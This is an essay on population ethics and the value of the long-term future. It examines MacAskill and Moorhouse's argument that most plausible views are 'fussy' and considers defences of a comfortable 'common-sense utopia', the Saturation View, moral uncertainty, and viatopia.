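Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying by comparing it with individual welfare. Someone with severe depression may have good health, plenty of money and a loving family, and still be much closer to the average person's welfare than to that of people for whom everything goes well. Depression is a persuasive example because it spoils the enjoyment of everything else. But if Ines has close friends and a cello and never learns physics, she lacks one good and the others are unaffected, which is how an objective list theorist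 would normally count it. Bronsteen and colleagues' participants didn't treat even sadness as ruining everything, since they gave the sad Richard a middling rating.

Multiplying is easiest to justify for population size and average welfare. If we value a world by its total welfare, we multiply the number of inhabitants by their average welfare, so no amount of one can make up for having none of the other. For happiness, freedom and variety, multiplying is a substantive claim about how goods combine, and easygoing liberals don't have to accept it.

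The assumption that the five factors are independent is also doubtful, because a society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably also think carefully about which goods to ban. If the factors always rose and fell together, the expected value of the future would be 1/6, more than five times what it is if they are independent, even though no factor would be better on average. About 13 per cent of futures would then be mostly great.

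*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, makes a different objection. Multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a future a value below zero, but a future could be worse than nothing if people spread suffering wildlife to other planets or punished wrongdoers with terrible cruelty. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two of them would multiply to a positive number, just as Ines's hatred of being bullied made the bullying count in her favour. The objection matters less for common-sense utopia, which contains very little suffering.

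### Better lives and more lives

Common-sense utopia might fall short in two ways. Each inhabitant might be able to have a better life than she has, or the world might have contained more lives, or different lives, than it does. Only the first kind of shortfall applies to Ines.

Even if everyone had a shortfall like hers, common-sense utopia would still be mostly great. Suppose all hundred billion people are at 85 and could be at 99. If we value the world by total welfare, it has 85/99, or about 86 per cent, of the value it could have with those people. For that figure to fall below 50 per cent, each person would need access to a life worth more than 170. So the individual complaint refutes easygoing liberals only if some lives are more than twice as good as wonderfully happy ones.

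Moorhouse and MacAskill think that some experiences may be that much better. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years. They doubt, probably rightly, that either man would really have made the trade. They still take the remarks as a sign of how extreme the best experiences are, and point out that minds very different from ours might be capable of much more. But an ecstasy that lasts for seconds might make little difference to a long life if nobody could prolong it.

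A world can fall far short of what was possible even if nobody in it could be better off. People could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a view that values worlds in proportion to the resources they use well, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Its members would have no reason to feel deprived, because their lives would be no better if strangers lived in other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this is why the shortfall might go unnoticed.

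Theories of *population ethics*, which compare populations of different sizes, disagree about whether it is a fault. Suppose that the same resources could support either a hundred billion people at 99 or ten trillion at 10. The *total view* adds up everyone's welfare, so the first world is worth 9.9 trillion and the second 100 trillion, about ten times as much, although every life in the second is much worse. A *critical-level view* subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. With a threshold of 20, the first world is worth 7.9 trillion and the second minus 100 trillion. No theory of individual welfare can settle this disagreement.

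One future can be worse than another even if nobody in it could have had a better life. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if only conscious experience matters, a world of striving, accomplished people might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines. But if the machines existed instead, the strivers wouldn't be better off, because they wouldn't exist. A striver has a shortfall only if someone could give *her* a more blissful life, and she might then have to stop being the sort of person who strives. The same distinction applies to the objection to a world of happiness machines. If a machine could never become anything else, its life may be poor, but it has no better life open to it.

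People might be able to answer the complaint about the whole world without disturbing anyone's comfort. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagines a bargain in which people who care about the Earth and their neighbours look after nearby resources, while people who want as many happy lives as possible settle other star systems. Each side might get nearly everything it wants. But if a better treatment exists and Ines hasn't had it, the bargain doesn't help her, because happy lives in other star systems don't reduce her shortfall.

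### In defence of easygoing liberalism

Easygoing liberals can start from a theory of welfare on which the comfortable future does well. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), MacAskill says that the future looks fragile to a hedonist, because a civilisation might not care about consciousness, or its members might not be conscious. But he thinks that whatever they are like, they will probably have preferences and satisfy many of them. He concludes that things look "a lot more rosy" to someone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfying preferences.

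Many inhabitants of a future made by AI might be AI systems. If desire theory is true, they could be well off without feeling anything. But such a future looks good on this theory partly because the theory's standard for welfare is easy to meet. A civilisation of unconscious systems whose designers gave them easy goals would do very well by this standard, and some people will take that as a reason to doubt it.

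A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* gives an example of the easygoing view. He thinks the best future is roughly one in which all sentient beings do what they want, and he pictures a universe full of computers running minds that each live in a fantasy world. The designers could simplify the scenery, since the minds would be just as satisfied. This is Nozick's experience machine on a vast scale, though the commenter allows that some minds might share a world. People who refused the machine in Weijers's studies would presumably not think this future close to the best, even if everyone in it got what they wanted.

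Contentment-based views offer easygoing liberals a stronger defence. On Gloor's tranquilism, an inhabitant of common-sense utopia who has no cravings has nothing better to hope for. St. Jules's account of interests also removes the complaint about the whole world, because failing to create a happy person leaves no interest unsatisfied. The only remaining faults would be the boredom, grief and envy that people still felt. This position is coherent, but it implies that happiness machines with no cravings would be better than common-sense utopia and that, as far as experiences are concerned, an empty planet would be no worse. Anyone who rejects these implications has to say that the inhabitants' joys or achievements count for something, which again leaves open that they could have had much more.

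Another defence is to question whether anyone can rank futures like these. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises a different proposal of MacAskill's, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), on which further lives of the same kind add less and less value, but its argument applies more widely. Mill thought that people differ too much for anyone to know in advance which way of life will suit them, and that a free society finds out through "experiments in living". Much of this knowledge exists only in what particular families, traders and communities do, so no planner can collect it. The essay also quotes Karl Popper's remark that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. A theorist who ranks futures therefore has to guess what people who have not yet lived will discover and come to value.

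The argument gives us good reason to be modest about any table of futures. Our lists of goods come from human lives so far, and a list made before the invention of music would have left out a great deal. But this doesn't show that common-sense utopia is close to the best future, since a comfortable society could more easily miss important goods if some remain undiscovered. The argument supports keeping people free to look for them, which is a reason to prefer common-sense utopia to a world of happiness machines, whose inhabitants will never discover anything.

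One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay doubted that giving up on theories of the best future would be an improvement. The essay's author replied that he had no objection to theorising, only to putting one's preferences into a formula and presenting the result as derived. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly avoid this criticism in *No Easy Eutopia*, since they say they don't assume any particular answers about population size or welfare. But their five-factor model assumes that the answers combine by multiplication, so the criticism partly applies to the model.

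The same liberal tradition also gives us a reason to worry about common-sense utopia. The Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* takes its title from Mill, who compared human nature to a tree that has to grow from its own inward forces, not a machine built after a model. It describes AI systems that suggest what to eat, what to watch and how to raise a difficult subject with someone we love, and calls the extreme case "autocomplete for life". People in common-sense utopia could freely choose to live like this, and they might be very happy with the results. If Mill is right, they would be missing much of what makes a human life go well, while a hedonist would see nothing wrong as long as the advice was good.

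A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that the best futures are rare but doubts that people should aim at them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to a small island. The reader instead pictures society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and would try to improve the ship. The reader's argument is that people will probably miss the island anyway, and a society that reliably moves towards better conditions will at least be doing well when they do. This seems sensible as practical advice, and it lets easygoing liberals welcome common-sense utopia as a stage. But a society can improve reliably only if its members can recognise better conditions, and satisfaction surveys would do little to help them if nearly everyone rates their life a 9.

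## How to judge futures when the right theory is uncertain

Suppose the people of a comfortable future agreed on a theory of welfare and could use it to score every life. They still wouldn't know how good their future was, because a theory of welfare doesn't include a rule for adding up scores across lives, or for weighing a few terrible lives against many good ones. They would probably also have doubts about the theory, and would have to make decisions despite them.

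### Easygoing and fussy views

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible ways of valuing futures are *fussy*, meaning that very few futures come out as nearly the best. On an *easygoing* view, many do. They classify a view as fussy if a mostly-great future would have less than about a 1 per cent chance, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes.

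Their argument is about how value grows as a civilisation uses more resources. On a *linear* view, twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. The total view is linear if twice the resources support twice as many equally happy people. To reach a mostly-great future on such a view, a civilisation has to use most of the galaxies within reach, and use them in nearly the best way. If each region contributes separately to the total, the best future contains as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for ages, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Suppose a civilisation fills every galaxy within reach, but uses only a fifth of its resources for the best arrangement and the rest for lives that yield a tenth as much value per unit. It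 achieves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent, of the possible value, even if everyone in it is glad to be alive.

Linear views also favour extreme gambles. On these views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which fills only one solar system. This seems absurd to many people, which is one reason to think that value is *bounded*, meaning that no future's value can exceed some fixed limit.

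### Counting good and bad separately or together

A view that sets an upper limit on value isn't necessarily easygoing. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is practically linear across the outcomes humanity can bring about.

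The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this can lead us to reject an option that gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of goodness. If we accept that drawback, we still have to decide how to combine good and bad. We could total the good and the bad separately, apply the limit to each total, and then subtract, or we could subtract first and apply the limit to the result.

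Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1, and that bad things count against a future in the same way. Humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad.

| | Limits applied separately | Limit applied to the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

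Separate limits favour the smaller, spotless future, and a single limit favours the larger one.

Let one unit be a star system as good as common-sense utopia. On this curve it is worth 0.5, about half the limit. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and makes every system wonderful except one, which is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. With separate limits, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad takes away 0.5, so the whole civilisation is worth no more than common-sense utopia alone. With two bad systems it is worth only a third. So although this view seemed easy to satisfy on size, it is extremely sensitive to suffering, since one part in 10²² is enough to prevent a mostly-great future. If suffering matters more than happiness, even less is enough.

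Applying one limit to the balance avoids this, because the civilisation would still be worth almost 1 even if 40 per cent of its stars were bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing, but they think it has implausible implications. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of bliss. That future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding common-sense utopia around one more star raises its value to 0.5, although hardly anything has changed. On this view, extinction may also be preferable if there is no limit on how bad things can get. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, extinction is better than any gamble between the two in which the worst has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

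### Whether most plausible views are fussy

The argument about separate limits assumes that the value of good things levels off after about one star system, but it could level off much later. If we replace the curve with *x*/(*x* + 10²¹), value starts to level off at about a tenth of the reachable stars, and using a twelfth of the stars well is enough for a mostly-great future. A civilisation that fills them all and makes 1 per cent of them bad still achieves about 90 per cent of the possible value. This view is much less fussy about both size and suffering, but it doesn't help easygoing liberals, because common-sense utopia on its own is still worth almost nothing. It is also hard to see why value should level off near the number of stars that humans happen to be able to reach.

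Easygoing liberals have a stronger position if they deny that more lives make a future better. If we value a future by the average welfare of its inhabitants, common-sense utopia is still mostly great, because its people have a welfare of 85 out of a possible 99, and a single bad star system among 10²² makes no noticeable difference. But the average view also has the ugly implication that if everyone alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

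Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views on which some futures can't be ranked against each other, so their survey omits some views a reasonable person might hold. The fact that most of the views they list are fussy doesn't show that fussiness is probable, because the views may not be equally plausible. Their argument is strong against someone who thinks both that more happy lives always make the world better and that common-sense utopia is close to the best future. It gives less reason to worry to someone like St. Jules, who thinks we do no good by creating interests just to satisfy them.

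### The Saturation View

The linear argument leads to a universe full of copies of one thing, and many people find that prospect bleak however happy the copies are. MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney responded with the *Saturation View*, which Forethought published as a draft in April 2026. On this view, another life or experience adds less value the more there already are of much the same kind.

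MacAskill first shows how two ordinary-looking principles lead to the universe of copies. The argument starts with a world of excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person benefits some people and harms nobody, so it seems to make the world better. Replacing everyone with a copy of that person then keeps the same number of people at the same level, so the result seems exactly as good. Together, these steps imply that the world of copies is better than the original, varied one. MacAskill thinks this is wrong, and concludes that both principles hold only when variety stays the same.

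He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel in a dark room. Each good experience sends current to the lights above its own colour and the colours nearby. Extra current makes a light brighter, but by less each time. The value of a world is how brightly it lights the whole wheel. Bad experiences light a separate wheel, which counts against the first.

MacAskill's simplified version replaces the wheel with a grid of nine squares. An experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and the squares touching it, and a square with total *x* is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose all of a world's 60 units of welfare come from the kind of experience in the middle of the top row. Six squares then get 10 units each, so the world is worth 6 × 10/11, or 5.5. Doubling the welfare to 120 raises this only to 5.7. Adding variety raises it much more. If half of the original 60 units came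 instead from the kind in the middle of the bottom row, the world would be worth 7.7.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety. Making a world of identical best lives more varied would make someone's life worse and nobody's better, and we could tell that person only that the universe had become more diverse. MacAskill replies that the value belongs to the pattern of the whole world. Anyone who thinks art or nature has value apart from its benefits to people also has to accept that a world can improve without improving for anyone. He adds that few of us would choose a very long life that repeated our best moment, even if we would never be bored. He thinks that if we accept some less perfect moments for a varied life, we might also accept some less perfect lives for a varied world.

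The comparison with art is fair, but the comparison with a single life is weaker. Someone who chooses a varied life gets to live it, but nobody lives all the lives in a varied world. MacAskill could answer, as he sometimes does, that the boundaries between people matter less than we suppose, but people who find that persuasive are probably sympathetic to the view already. His example also assumes that the copies are at least as well off as the people in the varied world, which depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can grant this. But it is hard to see how the copies could have friends if everyone is the same person with the same history, so an objective list theorist might prefer the varied world simply because its inhabitants have better lives.

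The view could in principle count against giving everyone Ines's treatment. If the treatment raised a whole population from 85 to 99 but made their lives almost identical, the world might become worse even though everyone gained. Someone who lost the treatment for this reason could fairly complain that she had been made worse off for the sake of a pattern that benefited nobody. MacAskill reduces the problem by suggesting that value should level off only after an enormous number of near-copies, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. In a population of a hundred billion, variety would then hardly matter, and the view would rank outcomes almost as the total view does. He also prefers to apply the view to experiences rather than whole lives. Applied to whole lives, it would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary lives.

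Like the fussy view about suffering, the Saturation View limits good and bad separately, but it doesn't imply that one miserable star system among 10²² must ruin a future. The misery there might be of only a few kinds, a tiny part of the possible range. So the extreme result about suffering depends partly on putting all good things under one limit and all bad things under another. MacAskill accepts that the Saturation View is still fussy for a different reason. Even a wide range of joyful human lives might leave out most possible kinds of joy if very different minds could have very different joys.

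MacAskill thinks the most serious problem for the view is what he calls *cheap suffering*. On this view, if a world already contains a vast amount of one kind of torment, adding more of it makes almost no difference to the world's total value. Creating one barely pleasant life could then justify adding a trillion more victims, even though they would suffer just as much as the first ones did. We could avoid this by limiting only the value of good things, but then a tiny chance of a sufficiently large hell would outweigh a near certainty of paradise.

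### Putting theories on one scale

Someone unsure which of these views is right might average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. But the result can depend on which life we use to put the views on a common scale, as Ines's choice shows. Suppose she thinks two theories of welfare are equally likely. On one, the treated life is ten times as good as her present life, and on the other it is no better. If we set her present life at 1 on both theories, the treated life is worth 10 or 1, which averages 5.5, and she should accept up to an 82 per cent risk of death to get it. If we instead set the treated life at 1 on both, her present life is worth 0.1 or 1, which averages 0.55, and she should accept a risk of only up to 45 per cent, though her beliefs have not changed.

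If she were unsure only how pleasant the treated life would feel, the first calculation would be right, because she knows how her present life feels and can compare the treated life with it. But if she is unsure which theory is true, her present life may have a different value under each theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through the same problem for whole futures. They imagine someone who splits her confidence equally among three views: one with no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one with limits on both, and one with a limit only on how good it can be. To put the views on one scale, they set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 under each view.

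| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

On average, common-sense utopia only just counts as mostly great, and a small change in her confidence could reverse this result. If her confidence in the view without limits rose from 33 to 38 per cent, and she divided the rest equally between the other two views, the average would fall below 0.5.

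She now must choose between two plans. The *safe* plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The *ambitious* plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia, which we take to be the worst feasible future. On this scale, the safe plan is worth 0.53 and the ambitious plan is worth −333, which is much worse than extinction.

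But we had no particular reason to set the best future at 1 on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider comparing the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with a limit only on good things both add up suffering without limit, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. To match them, we multiply every number on the view without limits by 10,000. We leave the other two views unchanged, because the best future is plausibly equally good on both.

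| | Safe plan, first scale | Ambitious plan, first scale | Safe plan, second scale | Ambitious plan, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 | 501 | 6,000 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 | 167 | 1,667 |

The ambitious plan is now about ten times as good as the safe one, even though her confidence in each view and each view's ranking of futures haven't changed. If we drop the assumption about suffering and suppose instead that the view without limits agrees with the others about how good common-sense utopia is, we multiply that view's numbers by 8,000, and the ambitious plan is still much better.

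Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. The best feasible future became far better on the view without limits, so anyone who kept that future at 1 had to shrink the value of everything else on that view. It does seem absurd that the view would have lost nearly all its influence on choices about outcomes of a fixed size because of a discovery about galaxies.

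They find it more plausible to equalise the views by how widely the values each one assigns vary across possible futures, so that no view has higher stakes than the others overall. On this method the safe plan comes out slightly ahead of the other. They draw no firm conclusion from the plans, but suggest that on the most plausible methods the view without limits has the most influence on choices between good futures, so an uncertain person should be fairly fussy too.

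Even if the second scale is right, that doesn't mean anyone may impose the ambitious plan's risks on other people. The average also depends heavily on one view that the person thinks is probably false.

### Letting people's own values decide

Governments have to make policy before philosophers agree on what welfare is, and they may not need that agreement. Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, defend *pragmatic subjectivism*, on which policy should promote whatever its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. They want policy to follow people's *personal welfare values*, the values people take to bear on their own welfare, rather than passing preferences. Their reason is respect for the people the policy is meant to help, and they don't claim that welfare consists in what people value.

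Ines believes the treated life would be far better for her. If that belief reflects what she values for herself, pragmatic subjectivism implies that a health service should offer her the treatment, even though she answered 9 on the survey. If she values contentment above everything else, the service should help her stay content. An objectivist's view of her life therefore affects the decision only if she shares it, which rules out people who have never heard of the better life, like Marta, or who don't care about it. An objectivist thinks those are the people who most need help.

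*No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* raises a related objection. Haybron and Tiberius accept that people can be mistaken about their own good, but think that their values tend not to be radically wrong. We can't check this without a theory of welfare. If officials act only where all the theories agree, such as on health and freedom from suffering, any of the theories would serve equally well and pragmatic subjectivism adds nothing. Officials would also have to separate people's values about their own welfare from their other values, which is difficult without some idea of what welfare is. Kwarciński examines the same proposal and similarly concludes that policymakers can avoid the concept of well-being in theory but not in practice.

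*No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* instead offers a compromise that takes one requirement from each family of theories. It counts only experiences that the person endorses and that are of something real. The article compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes ball games, one likes sports without physical contact and one likes team sports, so they choose volleyball. By this standard, Ines's enjoyment of her friends counts, but happiness in an experience machine doesn't, and neither does an understanding of physics that she doesn't care about. The compromise may be a reasonable basis for policy, but it isn't neutral, because it rules out from the start the objectivist view that the physics would benefit her anyway.

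Letting people's values decide is hardest when the policy determines who the beneficiaries will be. Mira's parents can't consult her values before choosing them, because she will approve of whichever values they pick, or at least judge them by wants they gave her. A civilisation that designs its members has the same problem with nearly everyone.

### Keeping options open

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed that a society that doesn't yet know what it should aim for should work towards *viatopia*, a state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who has no idea what to do with her life can still see that a good education would help. In the same way, MacAskill thinks, a society can pursue things useful for almost any aim, such as abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He thinks it should also keep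 many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win in the long run.

People aiming for viatopia and reformers who solve problems one at a time both want peace and abundance, but they differ most clearly over designed wants. A reformer who saw discontent as the problem could solve it by making people easier to please. Someone aiming for viatopia would have a reason to refuse, because people made content this way might never look for anything better.

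Ines could live in a viatopia and keep her 9. Nobody would require her to have the treatment or to feel dissatisfied without it, but the clinic would stay open and she would be free to find out what it does. This allows for the objectivist's complaint without assuming it is right. Finding out could take a long time, even with AI. In a November 2026 Forethought article about the *long reflection*, a period of debate about values that would be one form of viatopia, Stefan Torges writes that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." Ines might read everything written about the treated life in an afternoon and still not have become someone who could judge it.

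However, viatopia favors continuing to look. A tranquilist would see no point in asking people without cravings to keep wondering what they might be missing, and the wondering could make them restless. A life satisfaction theorist could object that if everyone already judges their life to be perfect, the search can only lower their welfare.

MacAskill would presumably answer that the search is worthwhile as long as these theories might be false. Suppose that a comfortable future is worth 0.9 on an easygoing view and 0.1 on a fussy one, and that keeping options open lowers its value by 0.02 on either. Suppose also that, if the fussy view is true, the search has an even chance of raising the future's value from 0.1 to 0.9, an expected gain of 0.4 before the 0.02 is subtracted. The search is then worthwhile for anyone who gives the fussy view more than a 5 per cent chance. This calculation sets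 the value of the best future at 1 on both views, as in the first comparison of the two plans. If the stakes are 10,000 times as high on the fussy view, a chance of about one in 190,000 is enough. So even a society that puts off deciding which theory is true has to decide how much the theories it doubts should count.
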